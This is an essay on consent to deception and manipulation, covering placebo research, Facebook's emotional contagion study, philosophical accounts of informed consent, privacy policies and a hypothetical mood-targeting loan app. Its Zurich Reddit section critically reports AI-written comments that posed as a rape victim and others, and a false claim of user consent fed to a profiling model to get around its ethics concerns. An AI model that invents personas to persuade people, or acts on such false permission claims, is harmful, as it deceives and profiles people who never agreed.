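Martin and Katz concluded that authorisation doesn't affect the size of the placebo effect, but their study was too small to establish this. From their figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.9 points in favour of the authorised group to about 1.6 points against it, so the warning could have removed much of the effect without the study detecting it. But the authorised group still had a clear placebo effect, which shows that deception can work on people who have knowingly agreed to it. This is enough to answer the claim that such an agreement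 must be self-defeating.

Nobody in either group refused to take part after reading the form or withdrew their data after the debriefing. In the authorised group, 90% said the warning had made them curious, 30% anxious and 5% angry. Nineteen of the 20 were content to have been warned, though six of these had no strong preference. Seven said they would have felt angry, disappointed or cheated without the warning. Yet only three of the 20 people who had not been warned said they would have wanted a warning.

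People may tend to approve of whichever procedure they experienced. Martin and Katz also suggest that people who have just learned of a deception may play down their feelings to save face, especially when the person who deceived them is asking. In either case, asking people afterwards whether they mind can't establish that they would have agreed beforehand. Martin and Katz warn that patients, who depend on their doctors, may react differently from healthy young volunteers.

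### When the permission is too vague

Um thinks authorised deception is promising but objects that agreeing to be misled about "certain aspects" of a study is too general. He suggests two ways to tell participants more. In "domain specification", researchers say what the deception will be about, for example by warning participants that it could concern how effective a pill is but nothing else. In "disjunctive informing", researchers list the possibilities without saying which is true, for example that a pill is either active medicine or sugar.

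Naming the domain seems more useful than listing the possibilities when an influence depends on a false belief. In placebo research, a list would probably change people's beliefs about the pill's effectiveness, although Um says it would not. Someone who hears that her pill may be sugar will probably expect less from it than someone who is sure it is a painkiller, and this expectation is what the researchers want to study. A list works well in an ordinary drug trial, where researchers need only keep people from knowing which treatment they have received and can do so without lying.

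Clarke (1999), in *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, proposed another solution, which he called indirect consent. The researchers tell everything to a trusted relative who knows you well, and who then advises you whether to take part. You don't know about the deception, but you can rationally rely on the advice when you decide, much as you might eat an unfamiliar food because you trust the agency that approved it. Clarke distinguishes this from letting someone else consent on your behalf, because you still make the decision yourself.

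Clarke hoped that institutions could do a similar job for people without an Aunt Mabel, but he acknowledged that an ethics committee wouldn't know each participant as she does. The committee could still check claims that participants can't. For the false-balance feature, an outside reviewer could confirm that the app never hides enough money to make someone miss a rent payment. Users would have much less reason to agree if the company paid the reviewer and could dismiss them.

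### What makes advance consent work

In the successful cases, people know what the deception is for. The smoker wants to stop smoking, and the audience wants the magician to amaze them. Knowing the purpose partly substitutes for knowing the details, because it lets people predict roughly what will happen to them. "To improve our services" is too broad to allow such predictions, since it could cover almost any change a company wants to make.

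Consent in advance also needs limits, because a purpose alone can justify too much. The smoker's friends had his purpose in mind when they invented the call from the doctor. Some limits come from convention, as in poker, but a new practice has no conventions to rely on, so somebody has to state its limits. For the false balance, the user and the app's provider might agree on a maximum of £100 and on showing the true figure before any large payment.

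The person must also be able to withdraw consent. This is hard to arrange, because the smoker may tell his friends to stop just when he most wants a cigarette, and he asked for their help because he expected such moments. If they ignore him, they may be respecting his earlier decision or overriding his present one. He could avoid the problem by agreeing with them beforehand that he can cancel the arrangement on any morning, but not late at night in a bar. This might be reasonable among friends. A company has more to gain from deciding that a customer doesn't mean it when she asks to stop, so it should usually let her stop at once.

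A later explanation matters because it corrects false beliefs and lets people check whether the other party kept to the agreement, which they couldn't do at the time. The smoker can find out that his friends lied about the shop, and thank them or tell them never to do it again. An app could send a monthly statement listing each day's true balance beside the one it displayed. Without such a record, a user would have to trust the company indefinitely about a practice designed to go unnoticed.

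Finally, it helps if the influencer serves the person's own aim. This can't be necessary, since poker players want to take each other's money. Placebo researchers don't deceive participants for the participants' benefit either, which Miller and colleagues contrast with the polite lies of everyday life. But the less the influencer shares the person's aims, the stricter the other conditions need to be. The smoker can leave much to friends who want what he wants. Poker players need strict rules, and research participants need a committee with no stake in the results. Miller and colleagues would also stop doctors from deceiving their own patients in research, because those patients are entitled to assume that their doctor is acting for them. A company that earns loan fees through its budgeting app is in a similar position, because users come to it for help but it has a reason to use their permission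 for something else.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

In two well-known experiments, institutions fell far short of these conditions. In the 2012 Facebook study, Kramer and colleagues altered users' News Feeds and used software to count the emotional words in more than three million of those users' posts, which contained 122 million words. The researchers did not read the posts, and they cited this as a reason the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which they treated as informed consent.

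Kramer and colleagues argued that even their tiny effects were important because Facebook had so many users. They estimated that an effect this small would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. If tiny changes in mood matter across a whole population, they also matter when an experiment causes them, which makes it harder to dismiss the ethical question because the effect was small.

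In its defence, Facebook pointed out that it already filtered the News Feed, because most users' friends posted more than anyone could read. The experiment didn't delete any posts, and users could still find them on their friends' own pages. Adam Kramer, the Facebook researcher who led the study, said after the outcry that the company had wanted to investigate a common worry that friends' happy posts made people feel left out. It had also been concerned that friends' negativity might lead people to avoid Facebook. He apologised for how the paper had described the research and for any anxiety it had caused, and said that the research's benefits might not have justified that anxiety.

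The appeal to the Data Use Policy was weak, and not only because few people read such documents. Forbes reported that Facebook added "research" to the policy's list of uses for personal information in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Even the later wording would have been inadequate, because it mentioned research alongside troubleshooting and testing and gave nobody reason to expect that Facebook would try to alter their mood. Users could decline the experiment only by leaving Facebook, and the company didn't tell participants afterwards that they had taken part.

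People accept a filtered Facebook feed as a way of seeing what is likely to interest them. Hiding a friend's good news from someone to see whether it makes them gloomier serves a different purpose, although the software does much the same thing in both cases. This difference weakens the argument that users had agreed to this type of influence because they knew or could have known that Facebook chose which posts to show them.

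Facebook could have used authorised deception by inviting users to join a panel for studies that would change their feeds in ways it would explain only afterwards. It could have listed things it would never do and provided a button for leaving. Volunteers might have differed from other users, which would have made the results less general. But the company had hundreds of millions of people to ask, and it could have sought their consent without telling them which posts it was holding back.

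The journal did not retract the paper. Verma wrote that research of this kind needs "sensitivity" and "vigilance regarding personal privacy issues". In October 2014 Facebook announced new research guidelines, which included an internal panel, training for its researchers and closer review of studies on sensitive subjects such as emotions. These measures may have prevented some bad experiments. But Facebook did not promise to ask users first, so the measures gave more control to its reviewers without giving any to the people in its studies.

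### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich's experiment involved outright lies. It took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with several million members, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds. Over about four months from November 2024, the researchers used multiple accounts to post more than 1,700 comments without saying that an AI had written them. The forum's moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers had contacted the moderators.

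The researchers compared three kinds of comment, according to their draft. Generic comments were based only on the post. "Community aligned" comments came from a model trained on comments that had previously earned deltas. Personalised comments also drew on the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views, which another model had inferred from their other writing on Reddit. Personalised comments earned deltas about 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, community-aligned ones 9%, and those by human commenters roughly 3%.

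These figures suggest that the AI was very persuasive but that profiling people added little to its success. However, the AI invented experiences in some comments, posing at different times as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The draft didn't separate the effect of these stories from that of the arguments, which makes the figures harder to interpret.

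The researchers also instructed the profiling model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so it needn't worry about ethics or privacy. None of the users had agreed to this. The researchers used the claim of consent to get the model to cooperate, and the users never saw it.

The researchers said a team member had reviewed every comment for harmful content before posting it. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that the study would have been unfeasible if people had known about it. The university at first told the moderators that the project had yielded important insights at minimal risk, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

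The moderators objected that people came to the forum to talk to other people, and that researchers had used them as subjects without their agreement. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on material from the same forum without posting there, by comparing AI replies with human ones outside Reddit. Such a test can't show what happens in a real conversation, but it undermines the claim that AI persuasion could be studied only in secret. Gallegos and colleagues found that AI labels barely affect persuasion, which also suggests that disclosing the use of AI might have affected the results less than the researchers feared, at least for comments that didn't depend on an invented life story.

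This experiment can claim a kind of advance consent more plausibly than Facebook's can, because people who post on r/changemyview ask strangers to try to change their minds. But they ask under the forum's rules, which require people to disclose AI-written comments, and those rules limit what they have agreed to. They have agreed to face arguments they don't like and perhaps some rhetorical tricks, but not comments from a fabricated rape victim. Inviting an argument about an opinion also doesn't give anyone permission to compile a profile from years of other posts.

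Before the study, the university's ethics committee described the project as exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its assessment was only advisory. The moderators said that the researchers then moved from the values-based arguments in their original plan to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. Because the committee could neither stop the study nor keep track of changes to it, it was a poor substitute for an independent reviewer on whom participants could rely.

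After the revelation, Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and said the company would make formal legal demands. The university issued a warning to the principal investigator and said its committee would review such studies more strictly. The researchers decided not to publish their results. Not publishing may discourage others from trying the same thing, but it doesn't give the forum's members back the choice they should have had. The public also learns less from the experiment.

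### Objecting to the experiment but not to the practice

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, thinks that critics of corporate experiments often object to the wrong thing. Companies constantly change their products without knowing how the changes will affect people. Few people complain when a company imposes a change on everyone, but many accuse it of treating people like guinea pigs if it tries the change on half its users and compares them with the rest. Meyer calls this the "A/B illusion". She argues that Facebook's users were already subject to an untested practice, because nobody knew how the ordinary News Feed affected their moods, and that the experiment was a way to find out.

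In 2019 Meyer and colleagues reported 16 studies of this reaction, with 5,873 participants in total. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions and could either print them on the doctors' badges or hang a poster in the treatment room. Participants generally found it appropriate to introduce either measure everywhere. They were more likely to object if the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which saved more lives. The pattern appeared across nine topics, including healthcare, self-driving cars and poverty, and it persisted even when there was no reason to prefer one measure to the other.

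One possible explanation is that people think a policy requires consent if it applies to half a population but not if it applies to everyone. That distinction would be hard to defend, because a patient whose doctor reads the precautions from a badge needs the same care and has the same claim to refuse whether the badge was assigned at random or required for all doctors.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn have questioned how general the pattern is. They found that people disliked a corporate experiment about as much as they disliked the worst treatment in it. If so, people may object to an experiment because it includes a treatment they would reject anyway, rather than because it is an experiment.

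The Reddit forum had banned undisclosed AI comments, so it wasn't objecting to the study of a practice it ordinarily accepted. Meyer's argument therefore does little to defend the Zurich researchers, although they could still say that they had exposed a danger that others were free to exploit in secret.

Her argument has more force against Facebook's critics, many of whom had tolerated years of filtering for commercial ends. But the feed they tolerated was meant to interest them. Users might have reacted very differently if Facebook had announced that everyone would stop seeing some of their friends' happy posts. Mislavsky and colleagues' findings suggest that the experiment should be compared with a policy like that, rather than with the ordinary feed.

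Even where Meyer is right that people are inconsistent, they could become consistent by objecting to ordinary practices as well as experiments. Facebook's everyday filtering also influenced people in ways they couldn't see, for purposes the company described only vaguely, and the company didn't tell them afterwards what it had done. If those were good reasons to ask for consent to the experiment, they were also reasons to give users more say over the ordinary feed. An experiment could at least help users decide what to agree to, if the company publishes the results.

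## Understanding data practices well enough to consent

Giving users more say over a practice helps them only if they understand it well enough to decide. Philosophers disagree about how much understanding valid consent requires, so people's agreement to a data practice might meet one standard and fall short of another. Whether people can meet a standard also depends on what it requires them to understand. Few could follow the mathematics behind a prediction about their mood, but many would understand a statement that a company makes such predictions and uses them to sell loans.

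### How much a person must understand

Faden and colleagues set a high standard by requiring substantial understanding for an autonomous authorisation. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* they add that someone who authorises an act takes on some responsibility for it and gives another person the authority to carry it out. They hold that she must understand that she is doing this, and must also understand the facts she would consider relevant to her decision, which usually include the risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an even higher standard as typical in medicine, where the patient should fully understand everything the doctor has disclosed.

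Many patients who join clinical trials fall far short of understanding what they are consenting to. In *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021), Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich discuss a survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials. Of these patients, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study was already proven to be the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Almost two-thirds did not recognise that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If valid consent requires patients to understand such things, researchers have been experimenting on large numbers of people without it. We would expect an outcry if that were so, but the trials have carried on much as before.

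Experts seem to waver when they see figures like these. One panel agreed on a list of facts that people must understand before giving samples to a biobank, which stores them for research. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants failed to understand at least one of the facts, even after reviewing the information and retaking the test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who didn't understand them. These panelists may have been lowering their standards for convenience, but Millum and Bromwich think the original standard was too high.

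Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, argued that a person needs to understand only three things:

1. that she is giving consent;
2. how to give or refuse it;
3. what she is consenting to.

The last of these means that the person giving consent and the person receiving it share an understanding of what the recipient may now do that he couldn't do before. Suppose a doctor asks to draw a patient's blood, and the patient thinks she wants to sketch it. His "yes" doesn't permit her to use a needle. If he knows that she will put a needle in his arm and remove some blood, he has understood enough, even if he doesn't know the risks or what the blood is for. Similarly, people lend their cars for an hour without asking where the borrower is going.

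In a harder example, Vincent agrees to let a doctor insert "a needle" into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He imagines an ordinary syringe, but the doctor uses a much larger needle, which he would have refused if he had seen it. According to Millum and Bromwich, his consent covers the large needle if he took the doctor to mean any medical needle. If he took her to mean only a syringe, and she meant the large needle, then they failed to communicate and he hasn't consented to either needle.

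This low standard for the patient comes with a higher one for the doctor. Millum and Bromwich imagine Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer and agrees to an experimental injection. His oncologist tells him about two risks and warns that there may be others. If there is a third risk that nobody yet knows of, his consent is valid, but if the oncologist knows of it and keeps quiet, his consent is invalid, even though he understands just as much. The difference must be that by withholding something she had reason to think would matter to him, she took control of a decision that was his to make.

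On this account, someone asking for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. Good motives don't excuse her, so a researcher who hides a risk to spare a patient worry can still invalidate his consent. A researcher also fails to disclose the risks if she explains them in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish. Millum and Bromwich add that researchers risk invalidating consent if they keep communicating in ways they know don't work when better ones are available, which is a concern for companies that rely on long privacy policies.

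Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, took a position between these two. He imagined a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter. A medic could pull the refugee out now, with a 50% risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who could do it safely, with a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse and kill the refugee first. They share no language, but the medic gestures that she could move the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up. The refugee knows what the medic proposes to do, and the medic has explained as much as she can. Dougherty still thinks the consent is invalid, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. He thinks the medic must instead act in the refugee's best interests.

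Dougherty didn't require people to understand everything they are told. He thought that someone who ticks a box without reading terms "of reasonable length" is responsible for her own ignorance. People can also accept risks they don't fully understand if they know roughly how likely and how bad the outcomes are. For example, a patient who can't follow an explanation of some side effects can still accept them if he knows they are common but minor.

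Dougherty's position seems the most plausible of the three. It explains why a thumbs-up isn't enough to permit putting someone's spine at risk, without making consent depend on every detail that might have changed the person's mind. It would still leave some of the cancer patients' consent in doubt, because the extra risk of joining a trial is more than a minor detail.

### What the permission covers

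Someone may validly consent to one thing while the other person does another. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, argued that consent can never be fully specific or fully explicit, and that more specific consent isn't always better. Like Healey, they thought consent waives particular obligations and leaves the others in place. A user who lets a budgeting app read her bank transactions to sort them has waived one claim to confidentiality for one purpose. The company can't treat this as permission to do what it likes with her finances.

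If consent is never fully explicit, its limits must depend on something other than the words used. In a 2013 article about people who deceive others into having sex, Dougherty argued that we waive only the rights we intend to waive. On this view, if someone would have objected to a feature of what happened had she known about it, she didn't consent to what happened. This view would help users a great deal, since hardly anyone who downloads a budgeting app intends to let the company infer her moods.

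Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, replied that Dougherty's view would make too much consent invalid. They discussed his example of Courtney, who lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty held that Courtney didn't consent to having those skis in her house, but that Candace was blameless because she couldn't have been expected to know. But Bromwich and Millum pointed out that two near-strangers about to have sex can be fairly sure that at least one of them would be put off by some fact about the other. If any such fact invalidates consent, they would have to question each other at length first.

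Bromwich and Millum also objected that Dougherty's view confuses lack of consent with regret. Someone who sleeps with a married man, knowing that he is married, may later feel so guilty that she wishes she had refused. The view seems to imply that she never consented, and that someone who was deceived did consent if she later finds that she doesn't mind. Bromwich and Millum agreed with Dougherty that a lie about something decisive invalidates consent, but thought it does so because the liar controls the decision. Candace couldn't have used a fact she didn't know to control Courtney's decision.

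This reply is convincing, and it doesn't excuse companies that hide what they do. A user who understood what an app would do can't say she never agreed just because she later wishes she hadn't joined. But if the company hid a feature because it knew the feature would put her off, it can't rely on her agreement.

Dougherty has since changed his mind, arguing in *The Scope of Consent* (2021) that the scope of consent depends on evidence about how to interpret it. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* illustrates why he gave up the earlier view. Suppose I lend you my summer house and tell you to bring your dog, which I believe is a golden retriever but is actually a Labrador. You may surely bring it, even though I meant to permit only a golden retriever. On Dougherty's new view, the relevant evidence is whatever both of us must reasonably accept, such as conventions, the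 context and what you know about me. It also includes what you would learn from the enquiries you ought to make, which may simply mean asking me.

Woodard objects that this gives people little help in a dispute, because they will disagree about what is reasonable. Bromwich (2023) makes a similar complaint in her review of *The Scope of Consent*. A company and its users may indeed sincerely disagree about what "personalising your experience" covers. But some cases are clear. Bromwich notes that someone who borrows a new car may run errands in it but not enter it in a demolition derby. A company with permission to sort someone's spending can't reasonably assume it may also watch for her worst moments and offer her loans. If in doubt, it can ask her with one question on a screen.

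### Where a careful reader gets stuck

A user who tried to read and understand everything before agreeing to it would first run out of time. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American who read the privacy policy of every website she visited, once a year, would need more than 200 hours a year. That was before most people owned a smartphone. A single internet-connected device can now come with terms of use, a privacy policy, a warranty and a software licence. The user would also have to keep checking for changes. Solove mentions an analysis of 122 leading websites, all of which reserved the right to change their terms without users' agreement, often with no obligation to tell them.

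A language model can now summarise a policy in seconds, so the 2008 estimate is no longer a good measure of how long it takes to find out what a policy says. But a summary can't include what the company left out, and users may not understand it any better than other short notices.

Short notices leave out details that matter, while complete ones overwhelm people. Helen Nissenbaum called this dilemma the transparency paradox. She and Solon Barocas thought that even well-informed users couldn't cope with a full account, because data practices are "volatile and indeterminate".

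Experiments give little reason to think simpler wording solves this. Solove cites research by Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton, who gave people privacy notices of varying simplicity. Simplifying the notices had essentially no effect on how well people understood them, how much information people were willing to disclose, or what privacy rights they expected to have. In a 2009 study, McDonald and colleagues compared several formats, including a short standardised one, and found that people couldn't reliably understand a company's practices from any of them. The GDPR requires plain language, but a comparison of privacy policies from before and after it took effect in 2018 found scant improvement in readability.

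Even a clear notice may not answer the reader's main question, which is how likely the processing is to harm her. European data protection guidance lists what companies must tell people at a minimum: who is in charge of the data, what the data are for, what types they include, the right to withdraw consent, and any relevant automated decisions. Solove points out that someone could know all this and still not know how likely harm is.

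She also can't judge the risk by considering each item of data separately. A small purchase at one in the morning or an hour of scrolling reveals very little about her. If both happen every night for a fortnight, and her spending on groceries falls at the same time, a company might reasonably guess that something is wrong. She could look through the list of data the app collects, find nothing she would mind a stranger seeing, and still be horrified by what the company concludes from it.

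Solove gives the example of an online shop that offers a customer 10% off if she lets it track what she looks at. She isn't planning to buy anything embarrassing, so she sees no reason to refuse. But she can't foresee everything she will look at, or what an algorithm will be used to infer from it. To work that out, she would need to know how the algorithm works and what other data it uses, which may include patterns found in the records of many other people. She may also hand over data she can't see, such as the time and place recorded in a photograph's file.

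A company can still explain some of its inferences. Users of the budgeting app couldn't work out from a list of data that the company infers low moods, but the company already knows this and can tell them directly, without teaching them statistics. When people don't know about such an inference, the usual reason is that the company hasn't told them clearly.

Uses that nobody has thought of yet are more difficult, because no notice can describe an inference that researchers will discover in three years. Miguel's consent was valid despite a risk that nobody knew about, but his case differs from the company's. His oncologist doesn't choose what the unknown risk turns out to be and can't ask again once the injection is in Miguel's arm. A company chooses what to do with old data, knows by then what it is choosing, and can ask again before it starts.

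A company might try to avoid this by asking for permission to use the data for any future purpose. But this permission would have limits, as the smoker's request for tricks did. In Dougherty's (2020) example, Cameron agrees to a surprise from Taylor, who then punches him. Cameron can reasonably complain that he never agreed to that. Similarly, permission to use a budgeting app's data for future purposes might cover a better way of sorting transactions, but not a new business predicting which users are about to become ill.

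Solove doubts that expertise would help much. He has studied privacy for more than 25 years, yet he says he doesn't know enough to decide confidently whether to use a smart doorbell or share his location with many of the apps that ask for it. To judge one company properly, he would want to question its engineers, inspect its security and read its contracts with other firms. Even if the company let him, he would have thousands more to investigate.

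Solove's argument is a good one against expecting people to calculate the risks of sharing their data, but a weaker one for saying they can't consent, because it requires much more understanding than Millum and Bromwich do. Solove may not know how well a doorbell company protects its recordings, but he knows that the doorbell films his front step and sends the video to the company. On Millum and Bromwich's view, that could be enough, provided the company hasn't kept anything important from him. On Dougherty's view, he would also need a rough idea of how large the risks are, and Solove says even he doesn't have one.

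### What people read and what they know

Most people don't try to read privacy policies or terms of service carefully. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 university students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a document that should have taken about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service, and they spent an average of 51 seconds reading them. The terms required users to share their data with the US National Security Agency and to hand over their first-born child as payment, but 98% of participants missed these clauses.

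The students may have trusted a study connected with their university more than an unknown company, and nobody would have taken their children. But people who spend under a minute on a long document must be relying on something other than its contents, such as what they already believe about how companies treat data.

Those beliefs are often wrong. For the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Can't Consent* (2023), Joseph Turow and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of more than 2,000 Americans. They reasoned that people can genuinely consent only if they know about companies' data practices and believe they can do something about them. They tested this knowledge with 17 true-or-false questions about basic practices and policies, and about 77% of people got nine or fewer right. Someone who guessed every answer would average eight or nine, but people could also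 answer that they didn't know, and many did. More than eight in ten didn't know that the main federal law on medical privacy doesn't stop health apps from selling users' data to marketers.

Eighty per cent of respondents believed that what companies know about them can cause them harm, according to the school's summary of the survey, and Turow said that people don't feel able to protect their data even if they want to. Facebook funded the work with an unrestricted grant, though the findings don't reflect well on its business.

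The quiz alone doesn't prove that people can't consent. Its questions covered data practices and laws in general, but people consent to particular agreements. A person could fail the quiz and still know what one app does with her location. On Millum and Bromwich's view, her ignorance of federal law might not invalidate her consent.

Misunderstanding what a privacy policy is matters on any view. The University of Pennsylvania reported that 56% of American adults didn't understand the term "privacy policy", and many took it to mean that a company won't share their data without permission. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 52% thought that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential. Someone who believes this and ticks "I agree to the privacy policy" thinks she is accepting a promise of confidentiality. If the policy allows the company to sell her data,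 she is in much the same position as the patient who thought his doctor wanted to sketch his blood. She knows she has agreed to something, but she and the company understand it differently.

People may misunderstand a privacy policy even after reading it. Kirsten Martin, who studies business ethics, found that people who had read a privacy notice still believed it protected their data better than it did. A company that knows this and still relies on such notices has a weak claim to have informed its users.

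### Surgery and aeroplanes

A defender of data companies can point out that people consent to many things they don't understand. Patients agree to operations without knowing how anaesthetics work, and passengers board aeroplanes without knowing how they fly, but we don't usually think that surgeons and airlines are acting without permission. If a patient can consent to open-heart surgery after a short conversation, it seems odd to insist that an online shopper can't consent to a website's cookies.

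The comparison is right about mechanisms. A user doesn't need to understand a prediction algorithm to consent, just as a passenger doesn't need to understand lift. But the passenger does know that she is agreeing to be flown to Madrid, and roughly how dangerous this is, so she meets Dougherty's requirements as well as Millum and Bromwich's. The patient knows that the surgeon will cut open his chest and that he might die. The user of the budgeting app may not know that the company infers her moods at all. She is more like a passenger who didn't know that the plane would stop on the way at a resort where the airline earns commission.

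Patients and passengers can also rely on other people's knowledge. A surgeon has a professional duty to recommend what is best for the patient, and Millum and Bromwich accept that doctors may have to help patients make a good decision even when valid consent doesn't require it. Regulators license pilots and inspect aircraft, and independent investigators study crashes and publish what they find, so a passenger can trust the plane without checking the engines herself. Someone who trusts an app with her data usually has much less to rely on. Some data regulators are active, but they rarely examine a product before people use it, and a person may never learn that she saw an offer because of something a company inferred about her.

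The risks of surgery and flying are also fairly stable. A surgeon can tell a patient how often an operation goes wrong, and the figure will still be about right next month. The risk of sharing data can change after a person consents, because it depends on what the company later decides to do, which other data it acquires and who buys the company. Consent means much less if the company can change how it uses the data afterwards by updating a web page.

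A pilot's interests are also better aligned with the passengers', because the pilot wants to land safely as much as they do. Surgeons are a less clear example, because some earn more by operating more often, which might worry a patient. But a surgeon doesn't normally profit from the operation going badly, whereas the budgeting company earns more when its users borrow on impulse.

These differences don't separate medicine neatly from data. Some data services resemble the aeroplane. A navigation app needs a driver's location to give her directions, she can see how the app uses it, and both she and the company want her to arrive. If the company uses the location for nothing else, her consent seems perfectly good, though she has no idea how the app chooses a route. Medicine also has problems with consent. Koch (2024), in *Reimagining Informed Consent*, argues that the American legal rule requiring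 doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know has failed to achieve its ethical aims, and that the law should move from disclosure to comprehension.

People can consent without technical knowledge when they know what the other party will do and have good reason to trust it with the rest. A company can't claim the trust people place in a hospital or an airport while rejecting the duties and inspections that justify that trust.

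### The policy version, read and unread

The typical user of the policy version ticks the box without seeing the sentence about moods and loan offers. She doesn't meet Faden and colleagues' standard, because she doesn't know about the mood inferences. The company might answer that she gave it a broad authorisation. Faden and colleagues allow for this, saying that a patient could autonomously authorise a doctor to make every decision about treatment. But such a patient intends to hand over the decisions and understands that he is doing so, whereas the user only wanted to see where her money went.

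Even by this lower standard, the company lacks valid consent for some of what it does. The user probably knows that ticking the box expresses agreement and that she could decline and not use the app. She also knows that the app will read and sort her transactions, since that is why she downloaded it. Her consent to this can be valid even if she never opens the policy. But she and the company share no understanding about her moods, so on Millum and Bromwich's account she hasn't consented to the company inferring them or to the timing of the loan offers.

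The company also fails its duty to disclose. It knows how it times the offers, it has every reason to think users would care, and people who ask for help with their budget would expect to be told. Yet it put the information where it knows hardly anyone looks. Dougherty would hold users responsible for ignoring terms of reasonable length, but a very long policy doesn't qualify. If the company had put the same sentence in a half-page notice and the user had skipped it, she would have much less to complain about.

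A rare user who finds and understands the sentence knows that the company may work out how she feels and choose when to send her offers. This is probably enough to meet the lower bar. But she still doesn't know that people in low moods accept more loans, or that the company earns a fee on each one. Faden and colleagues would say that she lacks substantial understanding if these facts would matter to her decision, as they would to most people. Millum and Bromwich could reach a similar verdict for a different reason, which is that the company knows both facts and has withheld them. If she would have refused had she known them, her consent is invalid.

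Dougherty's test is harder to apply to her. She knows that borrowing costs money, and she may know roughly how often she gives in to an offer. Someone with savings and no debts could reasonably accept the risk of being offered a loan at her weakest moment without knowing the details. For someone already behind on her rent, that risk is major, and she would need to know that the offers are more tempting at those times.

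The company could meet all three standards for most users with a short notice. On the sign-up screen, it could write: "When your spending and phone use suggest that you feel low, we show you loans, because people borrow more then. We earn a fee on each loan." This notice of about thirty words leaves out a great deal, including how the model works and how often it is wrong, so in a sense the transparency paradox still applies. But a short notice can include what users would most want to know, and the company knows what that is because it is the information most likely to make them refuse.

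## Consent obtained by pressure or by manipulation

A short, honest notice would solve only part of the company's problem. Suppose the company shows a user the thirty words about moods, loans and fees, and she reads and understands them. But it shows them to her at one in the morning, because it infers that she feels low and expects people in low moods to agree more readily. She knows what she is agreeing to, but her consent is still in doubt because valid consent must also be voluntary. Many writers think this requirement rules out manipulation as well as wrongful pressure.

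### Asking with the methods that need permission

If manipulation does invalidate consent, the permission route runs into a circularity:

1. Consent permits a manipulative practice only if the consent is valid.
2. Consent is invalid if the person asking for it obtained it by manipulation.
3. So a company can't get permission to manipulate someone by manipulating her into giving it.

On this view, people can still permit manipulation, as long as their permission was not itself obtained by manipulation. The smoker could permit his friends to trick him because nobody had manipulated him into asking them to.

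The company might answer that the user agreed at sign-up to let it choose when to make its requests, but this defence works only if that agreement was also valid. However many permissions the company collects, it must get the first through a request that did not manipulate her.

Companies can easily run into this problem because the tools they use to sell can also be used to get consent. The one-o'clock request uses the same profile as the loan offers. To choose the moment, the company has to infer the user's mood, which is one of the things it wants her permission to do. A request can also use the same interface, for example if the company makes permission for loan offers as hard to refuse as the offers themselves. Or it can exploit the same weakness. If the company relies on low moods to sell loans, it can't treat a "yes" given in that mood as good evidence of what she wants.

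The company could avoid all this by showing the same notice on a Sunday afternoon, with two equally prominent buttons. Some people who would have agreed at night would then refuse, but the company never had a good claim to their permission.

### Which influences make consent involuntary

The second premise is controversial. Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, accepted only part of it. They imagined a Dr Khan, who is struggling to recruit patients for a trial of a blood-pressure drug. A colleague advises him to make patients wait to see him and then ask them from behind his desk, in a white coat and stethoscope, because they don't like saying no to doctors. Mandava and Millum use "manipulation" for influences short of coercion that disrespect a person's autonomy, and they distinguish three kinds:

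- deceptive manipulation, which misleads someone about facts that matter to her decision, as when Bill tells Anne that the broken bicycle he is selling is in perfect shape;
- motivational manipulation, which gets someone to act on a desire that she would reject on reflection, as when a Hare Krishna member gives a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation;
- circumstantial manipulation, which wrongfully changes someone's options, as when Peter invites John to an expensive restaurant and then announces that he has "forgotten" his wallet.

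They consider all of these pro tanto wrong but think that only deception invalidates consent. The passer-by knows what she is giving and could walk away, so she can't demand her money back later. John could pay his half and leave, so Peter hasn't robbed him. Mandava and Millum base their test for controlling influence on coercion. They suggest that a threat invalidates consent once we would no longer hold the threatened person responsible for what she does, which is roughly when she has no reasonable alternative.

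They applied this to a vaccine trial in the Gambia, where some mothers said they had enrolled their children because they saw other mothers joining. If researchers exploited this by choosing enthusiastic women to speak first at information sessions, they would be manipulating the others, but the others could still give valid consent. The researchers would need a strong justification, such as a very valuable study that they could not carry out by better means, and Dr Khan has no such justification.

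On this account, the honest request at one in the morning is motivational manipulation. The user's consent is valid, and the circularity applies only to companies that deceive people when they ask. But the company still wronged her in getting her permission, and it can't justify that by pointing to its loan fees, especially when it could have asked at noon.

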